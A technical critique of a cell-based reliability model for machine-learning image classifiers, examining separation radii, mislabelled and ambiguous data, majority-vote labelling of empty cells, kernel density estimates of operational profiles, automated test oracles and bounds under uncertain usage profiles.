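A further experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much of the separation comes from the sparseness of the data. When they assigned labels to the images at random, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.737 to 0.231 for MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10. The drop supports their conclusion that images of different classes lie further apart than images of the same class. But even with random labels, which don't correspond to true classes, both datasets passed the separation test, since the smallest distance was still more than twice the usual radius. In CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones.

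Yang and colleagues acknowledge that classes might come close together in unlimited data, with the close images too rare to appear in their finite test sets. Those test sets are enough to support their argument about what classifiers can achieve on benchmarks. They give weaker support to a reliability claim of one error in 10,000 demands, where rare images may account for most of the errors.

### Classes that touch, wrong labels and unclear images

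No positive $r$ exists where two class regions touch. This can happen even when inputs have "physical meanings", the condition under which Dong and colleagues believe an $r$ always exists. A signal lamp that fades from lit to unlit passes through every brightness in between, and at the point where the correct label changes, two almost identical images have different labels. Separation requires that some inputs between the classes never occur. The estimated operational profile for the Siemens square has no such gap, because its smooth bumps give some weight to every cell, including those along the boundary.

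Wrong labels push the estimate the other way. A single mislabelled image in the middle of another class can bring the smallest distance close to zero, which is why the SVHN duplicates had to be removed. *OCCAM* (2024), which is about reducing the cost of running classifiers, reports a later check on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Images of different classes were typically well separated under three distance measures, applied to features from three networks. Among 40,000 training images there were four duplicates with conflicting labels, which the paper takes as a sign of very little label noise. But duplicates reveal a wrong label only when the same image appears twice, so the count is weak evidence about wrong labels on images that appear once.

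Unclear images cause the same difficulty even when nobody has made a mistake. In their underwater study, Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one label before estimating $r$, since a picture of two objects has no single correct class. This is reasonable when measuring a benchmark, but the camera will still capture such images in operation, so the cell size is based on cleaner data than the classifier will receive.

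The model sets the failure probability to 1 in any cell with data points of both classes, but this rule gives little protection here. Dong and colleagues call these cross-boundary cells and expect them to be very rare if the estimate of $r$ is good. But the rule has no effect until new data arrive, because the data used to choose the cell size can never put both classes in one cell, wherever the true boundary runs.

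The rule could matter a great deal if it applied to every cell the boundary crosses. On a 250 × 250 grid, a straight vertical boundary passes through 250 cells unless it lies along a grid line. Under a flat profile, 0.4% of demands fall in those cells. Setting them all to 1 would add up to 0.004 to a pmi estimated at 0.0049, and more if the profile is high near the boundary, as it is for the Siemens data. The published bound of 0.004899 is too small to allow for this increase.

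### True labels that change inside a ball

Even if $r$ is correct for the dataset, images in the same ball may have different true labels. A small change can alter an image's true label without changing the classifier's answer. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the answer but not the true label, this is called an invariance-based adversarial example. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found invariance-based examples inside norm balls and showed that classifiers trained to be robust were more prone to them than normally trained classifiers.

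Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their program took a digit from the MNIST test set and searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then altered the original to look more like that image, changing each pixel by no more than a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

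| Largest change to any pixel | Label changed, program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The limit of 0.4 is above the MNIST value of $r$ (0.369), but the limit of 0.3 is below it and equals the radius that Dong and colleagues use. So for about a quarter of the digits, a ball of that radius contains an image that most people would call a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which changes of 25/255 (0.098) reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, where the Liverpool radius is 0.100.

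A formal proof of robustness does not protect against changes in the true label inside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues took a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under changes of up to 0.4. On their 100 computer-made images, it matched the original labels 96% of the time and the new human labels 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the true label stays fixed throughout the ball. They also showed why a better measure of distance is hard to find. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour would classify every image correctly, so constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

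How much this harms the reliability model depends on which inputs occur inside a ball. The model draws them uniformly, and uniform noise almost never turns one digit into another. Even if the change needed only 20 pixels to move in the right direction by more than half of the allowed amount, the chance per draw would be $(1/4)^{20}$, about one in a trillion, so such images would hardly affect the measured failure probability. In operation, though, a hastily written 3 that looks like a 5 is a more likely input than a 3 covered in grey speckle. Tramèr and colleagues think that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain their altered images, because its digits are centred and straightened. This is a partial defence of the model, but an assessor could use it only after showing that operational inputs are as tidy as the benchmark.

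### Smaller cells and their cost

Dong and colleagues accept that $r$ is hard to estimate, and regard it as an indicator of a classification problem's difficulty. They propose monitoring the estimate as labelled data arrive, including data from operation, and redoing the partition when the estimate has changed significantly. This would fit into a dynamic assurance case, a safety argument that engineers keep up to date while the system is in use.

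Monitoring can reveal that cells were too large, but only after a bound based on them has been issued. It also requires someone to label operational inputs, an expense the model was meant to reduce. Since more data can only lower the smallest distance between inputs with different labels, each new partition will have more cells than the last, unless engineers discard the closest points as noise. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, halving the side length of the cells multiplies their number by $2^d$.

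For images, the first partition is already out of reach. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The side of a cell must be shorter than 0.737, so a single cell per axis is too wide and two, each with a side of 0.5, are enough. The number of cells is then

$$2^{784} \approx 10^{236}$$

The 60,000 training images can occupy at most 60,000 cells. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 coordinates. The smallest distance between classes in that dataset is 0.212, which requires at least five cells per axis, and five per axis gives $5^{3072}$ cells, or about $10^{2147}$.

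Zhao and colleagues call this an "explosion of the number of cells". They note that compressing the images into a latent space makes the operational profile easier to learn but does not reduce the number of cells to evaluate, because robustness is defined on the original pixels. For image datasets, they therefore evaluate a limited number of norm balls and leave the rest of the pixel space untested.

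## Finding the correct label of a cell

A cell of the right size has one true label, but the assessor still has to find it and cannot do so from robustness evidence. For example, if 10% of operational images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a pmi of 0.9, but an assessor who measured robustness against the classifier's own predictions would calculate a pmi of 0.

Measuring astuteness instead gives a failure probability of 0 in dog cells and 1 in all others, which yields the correct pmi of 0.9. However, it requires the true label of every cell. The assessor needs 62,500 labels for the Siemens square, and copying them from the classifier's answers would repeat the original mistake.

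In software testing, a test oracle is a source of correct answers, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Guerriero (2020) points out in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* that failures in ordinary programs can often be recognized without knowing the correct answer. An unhandled exception, for example, is a failure whatever the program was supposed to compute. When a classifier mislabels a photograph, however, its answer looks like any other.

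### The labelling rule

A cell that contains data points takes their label, so a mistake in that label affects every input drawn from the cell. If someone recorded a green point as red and the classifier correctly predicts green throughout the cell, the cell's failure probability is estimated as 1 when it should be 0. If the classifier has instead memorised the wrong label and predicts red throughout, the estimate is 0 when it should be 1.

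In an empty cell, a majority vote of the classifier's own answers replaces a human label. This assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. Dong and colleagues reason that a classifier that performs fairly well overall will rarely be wrong inside an empty cell.

With two classes, a classifier that beats guessing is right on more than half of the cell, so with enough draws the vote selects the true label. With ten classes, the assumption that the classifier beats guessing is too weak, because guessing is right only 10% of the time. A classifier that is right on 30% of a cell and gives one particular wrong answer on the other 70% easily beats guessing, but the vote selects the wrong label and gives a failure probability of 0.30 when the true value is 0.70. The rule requires the true label to be the classifier's most frequent answer in every empty cell.

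### What the vote does to an empty cell

Neither Liverpool paper works out the size of the error when the vote is wrong, but it follows from the rule. Let $s_k$ be the share of a cell's inputs that the classifier labels $k$, and let $y$ be the cell's true label. With enough draws,

$$\text{true failure probability} = 1 - s_y, \qquad \text{score from the vote} = 1 - \max_k s_k$$

The largest share is at least $s_y$, so the score never exceeds the true value. With $K$ classes, the largest share is also at least $1/K$, so an empty cell can score at most $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten.

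| Share of the cell the classifier gets right (two classes) | True failure probability | Score from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Suppose an empty cell is truly red, but the classifier labels all 1,000 draws green. Green then becomes the correct label by majority vote, and the cell is counted as having no errors. Because all 1,000 labels agree, their estimated variance is also zero, so the cell does not widen the confidence bound. If the cell's weight is 0.000032, twice that of an average cell on the Siemens grid, the estimated pmi is too low by 0.000032. A hundred such cells would make it too low by 0.0032, about two thirds of the published estimate of 0.0049.

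Smaller cells make this worse. A classifier usually gives the same answer throughout a small cell, unless its decision boundary (the line where its answer changes) crosses the cell. Only crossed cells can score above zero by the vote. On a 250 × 250 grid with a flat profile and no data points, a straight vertical decision boundary crosses 250 cells. Averaged over the boundary's possible positions, the smaller side takes up a quarter of each crossed cell, so the estimated pmi is about 0.001. On a 500 × 500 grid it is about 0.0005.

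Neither figure depends on where the true boundary lies, so a classifier whose decision boundary is entirely in the wrong place gets the same estimate as a nearly perfect one. Across empty cells, the vote in effect measures the length of the decision boundary, and a finer grid pushes the result towards zero whatever the classifier's accuracy. The model uses small cells to avoid having two true labels in one cell, so an assessor who shrinks the cells to remove that error makes the error from voting larger.

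### Why the bounds may fall below the test error

The vote may explain why the upper bound lies below the test error in three two-dimensional results. This explanation is inferred from the rule and the published figures and does not appear in the Liverpool papers.

The networks mislabelled 0.05% of their training points in the Siemens data, 0.37% in the sparse data and 0.04% in the dense data, far less than in testing. Dong and colleagues describe the collected points on the Siemens square as the training set. If those points supply the cell labels, the cells with reliable labels are those where the network has already learned the correct label. Most of its errors on new points would then fall in empty cells, where the vote can keep them from being counted.

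If the classifier is wrong on every input in an empty cell, the estimated pmi is too low by that cell's full probability. So if the test points follow the estimated profile, such cells would need a total probability equal to the gap between the test error and the estimated pmi to explain that gap on their own.

| Dataset | Test error minus estimated pmi | Equivalent number of cells, flat profile | Equivalent strip across the square |
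|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0131 | 819 of 62,500 | 0.013 wide |
| Sparse synthetic data | 0.0717 | 4,482 of 62,500 | 0.072 wide |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.0027 | 663 of 250,000 | 0.003 wide |

The network would only need to misplace a straight boundary by about three cells for the Siemens data and little more than one cell for the dense data. The sparse data would require about 18 cells, which is a large displacement, but a network that mislabels 8% of its test points must be wrong over a sizeable area somewhere. Most cells would also have to be empty, which seems likely because even 10,000 data points would leave at least 52,500 of the 62,500 Siemens cells empty.

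The vote could account for the entire gap in all three cases, but test points that do not follow the estimated profile could also be responsible for part of it. The early image trials do not resolve this. For MNIST, Zhao and colleagues evaluated 170,000 cells in a compressed latent space. The dataset has only 70,000 images, so at least 100,000 cells contained none. Yet the estimated pmi was 0.0365, above the test error of 0.0235. In those trials, the group tested each cell on norm balls around sampled images, and failures on the altered images may have outweighed any that the vote hid.

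The code is public, so anyone could check this explanation by placing the test points on the grid. If the vote is the cause, most of the misclassified points will lie in empty cells with scores close to zero.

### Failure regions and human labels

Zhao and colleagues use the term "failure regions" for places where the classifier does worse than random labelling. They propose developing a way to detect these regions and paying people to label them.

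In a partition this fine, errors usually take the form of failure regions, which they present as a special difficulty. A classifier that gives one answer throughout a small cell is either entirely right there or entirely wrong, and if it is wrong it does worse than guessing. Even a classifier with 98.2% accuracy could have all of its errors in cells that it gets entirely wrong.

The most cautious alternative is to set the failure probability of every empty cell to 1, as the model already does for cells with data points of both classes. The vote could then no longer lower the bound. But with 10,000 data points and a flat profile, the bound on the Siemens square would be at least 0.84, which is too high to be useful.

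Obtaining labels is more promising, since a single label turns an empty cell into an ordinary one. Labelling the most probable cells first works well if a few cells hold most of the probability, but the smooth profile on the Siemens square spreads it more evenly. A thousand cells make up 1.6% of the grid, and even if each had twice the average probability, together they would hold only 3.2% of the total.

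An assessor could instead draw empty cells at random in proportion to their weights, have a person label one input from each, and count how often the vote was wrong. If the vote was right in all of 2,995 cells, the assessor could be 95% confident that it is wrong in less than 0.1% of empty cells by weight. But plain operational testing also needs 2,995 labels to support a pmi below 1 in 1,000, so an assessor who checks the vote to that standard no longer saves labels by relying on it.

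Better sampling can reduce the labelling effort. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2021 method by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo uses information about likely misclassifications to choose which operational inputs people should label. It exposes many errors while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased. *DeepSample* (2024) also concerns sampling-based testing of operational accuracy.

Some empty cells may have no correct label. Dong and colleagues expect most of them to stay empty forever, because few small regions of pixel space correspond to physically plausible images. Software can screen out meaningless inputs only imperfectly. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), automated validity checks agreed with human judgement 78% of the time. For one generator of ImageNet pictures, agreement was 60%, because the checks accepted images that people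 did not consider real-world.

### Automated oracles

Both Liverpool papers express the hope that automated oracles will eventually relax their assumption, and cite Guerriero's work. His oracle flags as a failure any answer that breaks one of a set of rules. Some rules come from experts in the application, others from the training data, and the rest from patterns in the network's output when it makes mistakes.

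Guerriero tested it on a network that classifies MNIST digits, using 20,000 images per run with their labels hidden. He compared it with a majority vote among that network and two others.

| Source of the verdict | Average reliability over five runs | Implied pmi |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.960 | 0.040 |
| Rule-based oracle | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| Majority vote of three networks | 0.986 | 0.014 |

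The rule-based oracle nearly doubled the estimated failure probability, and the majority vote cut it by almost two thirds. Guerriero prefers the first error because underestimating reliability is safer than overestimating it. However, his oracle's expert rules relied on knowing whether each digit was below five, which an assessor may not know.

*Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate* (Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea into ICOS and tested it on twelve networks across four image datasets. It compared ICOS with a majority vote and with SelfChecker, which raises an alarm when a network's internal layers are inconsistent with its final answer. The ranges below cover all twelve networks, and those for ICOS are from the version with more finely divided expert rules.

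| Oracle | Failures detected | Correct answers flagged as failures |
|---|---|---|
| ICOS | 61–84% | 0.8–46% |
| SelfChecker | 72–89% | 0.5–45% |
| Majority vote of three networks | 29–50% | 0.2–5% |

The majority vote missed more than half of the failures on eleven of the twelve networks. Guerriero and colleagues explain that networks trained on the same data tend to agree, including when they are wrong. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) had already reported that comparing several networks misses errors on which they all agree. The Liverpool rule for empty cells is more prone to this problem, since all its votes come from one network classifying nearly identical inputs.

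ICOS and SelfChecker detect more, but their false alarms are a serious problem when the classifier is reliable. SelfChecker's lowest false-alarm rate was 0.52%, on an MNIST network where it caught 72% of failures. At those rates, a classifier with a true pmi of 0.001 would appear to have a pmi of about 0.006, and nearly nine tenths of the flagged answers would be correct. An assessor could subtract the expected false alarms, but would need thousands of labelled inputs to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely enough.

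Much of ICOS's success also comes from the expert rules, which in the experiments supplied the group of classes an image belonged to, such as animals or non-animals. With the automatically learned rules alone, ICOS detected 72% of failures on CIFAR100 but only 13% on MNIST, where the networks were most accurate and failures were hardest to find.

Training data that do not match operation weaken these oracles further. Guerriero and colleagues swapped the labels of two digits in the training set to simulate a mismatch. ICOS handled the swap when its expert rules placed the two digits in different groups, as with 2 and 7. When they swapped 6 and 8, which both versions of the rules put in the same group, ICOS and SelfChecker performed equally badly. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) builds a similar oracle from the same three sources of knowledge, and warns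 that oracles based only on the training data and the network are particularly sensitive to changes in operating conditions.

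## Estimating how often inputs fall in each cell

Even if every cell has the right label, the estimated pmi is only as accurate as the cell weights. Estimating these weights requires a large collection of operational inputs and a way to turn those scattered points into a probability for every cell.

The Liverpool group chose kernel density estimation, which spreads each point's weight over the surrounding area. Counting the points in each cell is too crude on a fine grid, because it gives every empty cell a weight of zero.

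### From data points to cell weights

For inputs with one coordinate and $n$ data points $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the estimated density at $x$ is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

The kernel $K$ sets the shape of the bump over each point, usually a bell curve, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. With three points at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and a bandwidth of 0.1, the two nearby points contribute 0.352 each at $x = 0.25$ and the distant one almost nothing. The density there is the sum, 0.704, divided by the number of points times the bandwidth, 0.3, which gives 2.35. At $x = 0.5$, in the gap between the points, the density is 0.37.

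For inputs with $d$ coordinates, Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives the general form:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{nh^d}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

The factor $h^d$ keeps the total probability at 1. Zhao et al. and Dong et al. print $h$ instead of $h^2$ for their two-dimensional data, but their results show that they computed with $h^2$. A two-dimensional bell curve with $h = 0.2$ has a peak of $1/(2\pi h^2)$, or 3.98, so the estimated density cannot exceed 3.98. With the printed factor, the limit would be 0.80. The estimated pmi would then have to be smaller than the average cell failure probability, but the published pmi is 1.64 times that average.

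Using the density at a cell's centre for the whole cell causes negligible error on the Siemens square, because the density is almost linear within a cell. Even at the top of a bump, the error is about 0.003%.

The edges of the square cause a larger error, since bumps near them extend outside it. If the data were spread evenly, 29% of the weight would land outside the square, and a corner cell would get only a quarter of its true weight. The Siemens data are concentrated towards the middle, so they lose less. Chen mentions special boundary kernels as a remedy, but the formula in the Liverpool papers has no correction. Lost weight lowers the estimated pmi unless the assessor rescales the weights to add up to 1.

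The Liverpool group used the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty of each weight. The bootstrap draws $n$ points from the $n$ data points with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the density to the drawn points, and repeats the process many times. The variance of the refitted densities at a cell's centre, multiplied by the square of the cell's area, is the variance of the cell's weight. If the density is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the refits, the weight is 0.000032 with a standard deviation of 0.0000008.

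Every refit uses the same bandwidth and blurs the data by the same amount, so the variance does not include any error caused by the blurring. Chen warns that intervals that leave out this error may cover the true density much less often than the stated 95%. The weights of neighbouring cells also rise and fall together across refits, but the model assumes they are independent.

### What a bandwidth of 0.2 hides

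Choosing a bandwidth means trading two errors against each other. Chen's formula for the average squared error over the whole input space has the form

$$\text{error} \approx A\,h^4 + \frac{B}{n h^d}$$

The first term comes from blurring. More data do not reduce it, and $A$ is large if the true density has sharp peaks. The second term comes from random variation in the sample, and grows when the bumps are so narrow that few points contribute at any one place.

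The best bandwidth depends on $A$, which can't be calculated without knowing the density. According to Sheather (2004), the simplest solution is to calculate $A$ as if the data came from a familiar family of distributions, a rule of thumb that *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (Silverman, 1986) made popular for kernel estimates. The Liverpool group used cross-validation instead. The shape of the kernel matters much less than its width.

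With the group's bandwidth of 0.2, a bump's height changes by only 2% from one cell to the next, even where it is steepest. Narrower bumps would separate the cells but need far more data. With 10,000 points and a density of 1, the second term gives a standard error of about 1.4% for a bandwidth of 0.2 and 71% for a bandwidth of 0.004. Reducing the error at 0.004 to 1.4% would take 25 million points.

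Suppose a robot is parked a tenth of the time, and all the images from that time fall in one cell, where the classifier is always wrong. These failures alone contribute 0.1 to the pmi. If the other inputs are spread evenly, the density estimate gives this cell a weight of about 0.00002, nearly 5,000 times too small, and assigns the rest of the weight for parked time to cells where the classifier may make no errors.

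Smoothing also distorts less extreme patterns. If operational inputs cluster along the class boundary in a band with a standard deviation of 0.05, a bandwidth of 0.2 flattens the band to about a quarter of its true height. On the Siemens square, where most errors lie near the boundary, this blurring would make the estimated pmi too low. Cross-validation normally chooses a narrower bandwidth when data are plentiful and the band is that sharp, so the choice of 0.2 is some evidence that the profile is smooth. But cross-validation measures fit over the whole dataset, and the pmi depends on the 0.3% of the square that the classifier mislabels.

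The ceiling of 3.98 may also help explain why the published bound is below the test error of 0.0180. The average cell failure probability was 0.002982, so no arrangement of the data could have raised the estimated pmi above 0.0119 unless the group rescaled the weights. If the test points are concentrated where the classifier errs, a profile this smooth cannot reproduce their error rate.

### How the need for data grows with dimension

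Balancing the two error terms gives a best bandwidth proportional to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$ and an average squared error proportional to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Chen prints an exponent half as large, which does not follow from the two terms. *Lecture 19*, a set of university course notes, gives the general rate as $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for a density that can be differentiated $\beta$ times, which matches the error rate above when $\beta$ is 2.

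On a square, the best bandwidth shrinks so slowly that bringing it from 0.2 down to 0.004 takes $50^6$, or about 16 billion, times as much data. Further coordinates make matters worse. Another set of notes, *The curse of dimensionality*, calculates how many points match the accuracy of 100 points on a line:

| Coordinates | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 251 |
| 3 | 631 |
| 4 | 1,585 |
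| 5 | 3,981 |
| 6 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 25,119 |
| 8 | 63,096 |

Dong and colleagues compress each of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 to 16 coordinates. By the same rule, matching the accuracy of 100 points on a line, which is a modest standard, takes 100 million points in 16 dimensions and about $10^{315}$ in the 784 dimensions of an uncompressed MNIST digit.

Statisticians use "high-dimensional" for inputs that would be tiny in image recognition. *Nonparametric Density Estimation for High-Dimensional Data* (2019) applies the term to anything above three dimensions. In *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021) tested a kernel method on samples of 100,000 points. The method performed poorly above five dimensions unless the data had a simplifying structure, and they believed the same was true of all classical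 kernel procedures.

Dong and colleagues note that when inputs have many coordinates, the single bandwidth becomes a matrix that the assessor must tune, and storing the data and looking up densities become slow. They cite faster algorithms for storage and lookup, but these don't reduce the amount of data needed.

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, which can make it easier to estimate how often they fall in each cell. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, advises never ignoring such low-dimensional structure. It describes kernel density estimation as a poor choice in high dimensions because the method's error shrinks at almost the same slow rate whatever the density looks like.

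### Deep density models

Deep generative models are designed to learn this structure. Glow, for example, passes an image through reversible steps and calculates its density from where it ends up in a simple distribution. In principle, such a model could supply the operational profile for whole photographs.

However, the densities can be badly misleading. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles could give higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A mathematical analysis showed that, for one type of Glow model, the effect would persist whatever its parameter values. The suspected cause is that the models capture low-level statistics rather than what the pictures show. The paper leaves open whether the problem is a basic limitation of likelihoods in high dimensions.

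Geometry helps explain this result. A Gaussian distribution with 3,072 coordinates, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its centre, but almost all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away. Smooth, low-contrast images could therefore lie near the centre and have very high density, yet never occur in operation. The reliability model would then give cells around those images more weight than cells around the inputs the classifier actually receives.

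Later methods use other scores to detect foreign images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) compared several of them on models trained with CIFAR-10, using house numbers at nine levels of brightness as the foreign images. It measured the chance that a house number is scored as more foreign than a CIFAR-10 image, so guessing gives 0.5. One version of a likelihood-ratio score reached 0.947 at normal brightness but fell to 0.312 when the house numbers were 1.8 times as bright. The best version of SVD-RND, another method, stayed between 0.944 and 0.993. These scores only rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are, and do not give the probability that an input falls in a cell.

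*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) assesses systems built from several language models without estimating a density. It sorts demands into a few broad classes, whose probabilities an assessor can estimate by counting. Counting needs far less data than estimating a density, but the classes are much too broad for one label to be correct for every demand in a class, so the assessor has to check the answer to each demand.

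### Balanced datasets and unbalanced operation

Even a perfect density estimate describes only the data used to make it. CIFAR-10 has exactly 6,000 images in each of its ten classes by design, but no camera in real use would record ships and frogs equally often. For such cases, both Liverpool papers propose building a separate operational dataset, which they describe as a manageable engineering task because it needs no labels.

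Reweighting is the easiest way to make a dataset reflect operational use. Each data point gets a weight equal to its class's share of operation divided by its share of the dataset, and the density estimate scales the bump at each point by that weight. For a warehouse robot that meets 70% pallets, 25% people and 5% forklifts, a dataset with 1,000 images of each would have weights of 2.1, 0.75 and 0.15. The estimate becomes noisier because the heavily weighted points dominate it. By a standard measure, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 3,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 1,800 unweighted ones.

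Class weights cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of inputs within a class. If photographers took all the pallet photos in daylight, for example, changing the weight of the pallet class does not add any pallets photographed at night. Weighting also cannot account for other inputs that are missing from the dataset.

Simulation can fill such gaps with any number of night scenes, but an engineer has to decide how many the robot will meet. Dong and colleagues accept simulation if its fidelity can be justified, it covers enough scenarios and some real-world tests confirm it. They would also have experts adjust data from earlier products, which they say is not uncommon for traditional software. An expert's estimate that a robot will work at night between 5% and 20% of the time is useful if the assessor carries the whole range into the result.

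### When the profile changes

Such a range would matter for a hypothetical outdoor robot whose classifier has a different failure probability in each kind of light and whose hours of use change with the season.

| Light | Failure probability | Share of demands, summer | Share of demands, winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.001 | 75% | 50% |
| Dusk | 0.004 | 20% | 30% |
| Night | 0.030 | 5% | 20% |
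| **pmi** | | **0.00305** | **0.00770** |

The pmi rises by a factor of 2.5 from summer to winter. An assessor who notices the change only needs to recalculate the weighted sum.

To notice a change in the operational profile, Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile at runtime from incoming data, using a version of kernel density estimation designed for data streams. They would pair it with a change-point detector, a program that raises an alarm when the data stop following their earlier distribution. Without a detector, the estimate mixes old data with new. If it uses the last 1,000 demands and the share of night-time demands jumps from 5% to 20%, the estimated share is still only 8% after 200 demands from the new profile.

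A detector would easily catch this jump, since those 200 demands include about 40 at night instead of the expected 10. Small shifts take longer to detect. If the night share rises from 5% to 7% at the expense of daytime, the pmi goes up by almost a fifth, but it takes about 1,070 independent demands for the excess of night demands to reach three standard deviations. At 20 demands an hour, that is more than two days. Until then the robot runs on an outdated bound, and the alarm comes too late to prevent any errors it makes in that time.

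### Bounds for an uncertain profile

Software reliability researchers have also looked for bounds that hold when the operational profile is partly unknown. Dong and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Bishop and Povyakalo on a conservative confidence bound for systems whose test profile differs from their operational profile.

A simple guarantee for this situation follows from the definition of pmi. If no region of the input space is more than $c$ times as likely in operation as in testing, then

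$$\text{pmi in operation} \;\le\; c \times \text{pmi under the test profile}$$

After 2,995 tests without an error, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the pmi is below 0.001 for the test profile. If some inputs may be up to $c = 4$ times as common in use as in testing, the bound rises to 0.004, and returning it to 0.001 takes 11,982 error-free tests in total. The assessor has to justify $c$ by other means, and no finite $c$ exists if operation includes inputs that testing never produces.

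Where the assessor has a usage log, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range for each class's share. Tunctürk and colleagues argue that choosing a single Dirichlet distribution as the prior for these shares commits the assessor to a belief about usage that a short log can rarely support. The imprecise model allows every Dirichlet prior with the same total strength $s$. If $m_k$ of the $M$ logged demands fall in class $k$, the expected share of that class lies between

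$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

The prior acts like $s$ extra demands that could have fallen in any class. The expected pmi is highest when all $s$ of them fall in the class with the highest failure probability.

Suppose the outdoor robot's summer log has 200 demands: 150 by day, 40 at dusk and 10 at night. With $s = 2$, the expected pmi lies between 0.0030 and 0.0033. A log of 20 demands in the same proportions gives a range of 0.0029 to 0.0055.

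These limits reflect only the choice of prior, so they cover less of the uncertainty than they may seem to. The expected night share runs from 5.0% to 5.9%, but with 10 night demands out of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 2.4% to 9.0%. At 9.0%, with the extra demands taken from daytime, the pmi would be 0.0042. The winter value of 0.0077 can't be predicted from a summer log of any length.

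Tunctürk and colleagues worked through a case with an uncertain profile. Three language models extracted a chemical's hazard statements from an official web page, and a majority vote combined their answers. With an assumed profile of 20% substances with one statement and 80% with several, the estimated failure probability ranged from 0.036 to 0.062. When they let the share of substances with one statement vary between 5% and 35%, the width of the range grew from 0.0264 to 0.0382, with limits of about 0.029 and 0.067. Test evidence about the models still accounted for most of the width.

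They declared this profile rather than estimating it from a log. A log would not have helped directly, because sorting a substance into its class requires the official list of its hazards, which is what the system is supposed to find. The Liverpool model does not have this problem, because an input's coordinates determine its cell.

A fine grid does not suit the imprecise Dirichlet model, though. With 10,000 points and $s = 2$, all the empty cells together could receive at most 0.02% of the weight, even if most future inputs will fall in them. Smoothing gives those cells plausible weights, but the confidence bound then depends on the smoothed profile being almost exactly right. On the Siemens square, the published 97.5% bound exceeds the estimated pmi by 0.000008. Moving eight inputs in a million from cells without errors to cells that the classifier always gets wrong would raise the true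 pmi by the same amount.

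## Measuring the failure probability inside a cell

Once the assessor has a weight and a correct label for a cell, they still need to find out how much of the cell the classifier gets wrong. The Liverpool group did this by sampling. Other researchers have written programs that prove properties of a network across a whole region, and an assessor could use these instead of sampling or alongside it.

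| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The cell, its label, a distribution of inputs, and the classifier as a black box | An estimate and an upper limit | The limit holds with a stated confidence |
| Worst-case verification | The cell, its label, and the network's internal parameters | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | A proof covers every input in the cell, however often each one occurs |
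| Probabilistic verification | The cell, its label, a distribution of inputs, and the network's internal parameters | A lower and an upper bound on the failure probability | The bounds are certain if the program calculates every probability exactly |

### Sampling and the cell without failures

In simple Monte Carlo sampling, the assessor draws $n$ random inputs from the cell and counts the number $k$ that the classifier gets wrong. For such counts, the formulas that Dong and colleagues use for the estimate and its variance reduce to

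$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda_i) \approx \frac{\hat\lambda_i\,(1-\hat\lambda_i)}{n-1}$$

They treat the estimate as normally distributed, which is reasonable when $n$ is large and errors are not too rare. But if the classifier makes no errors on the sampled inputs, the variance is zero and so is the upper limit, regardless of how many inputs the assessor drew.

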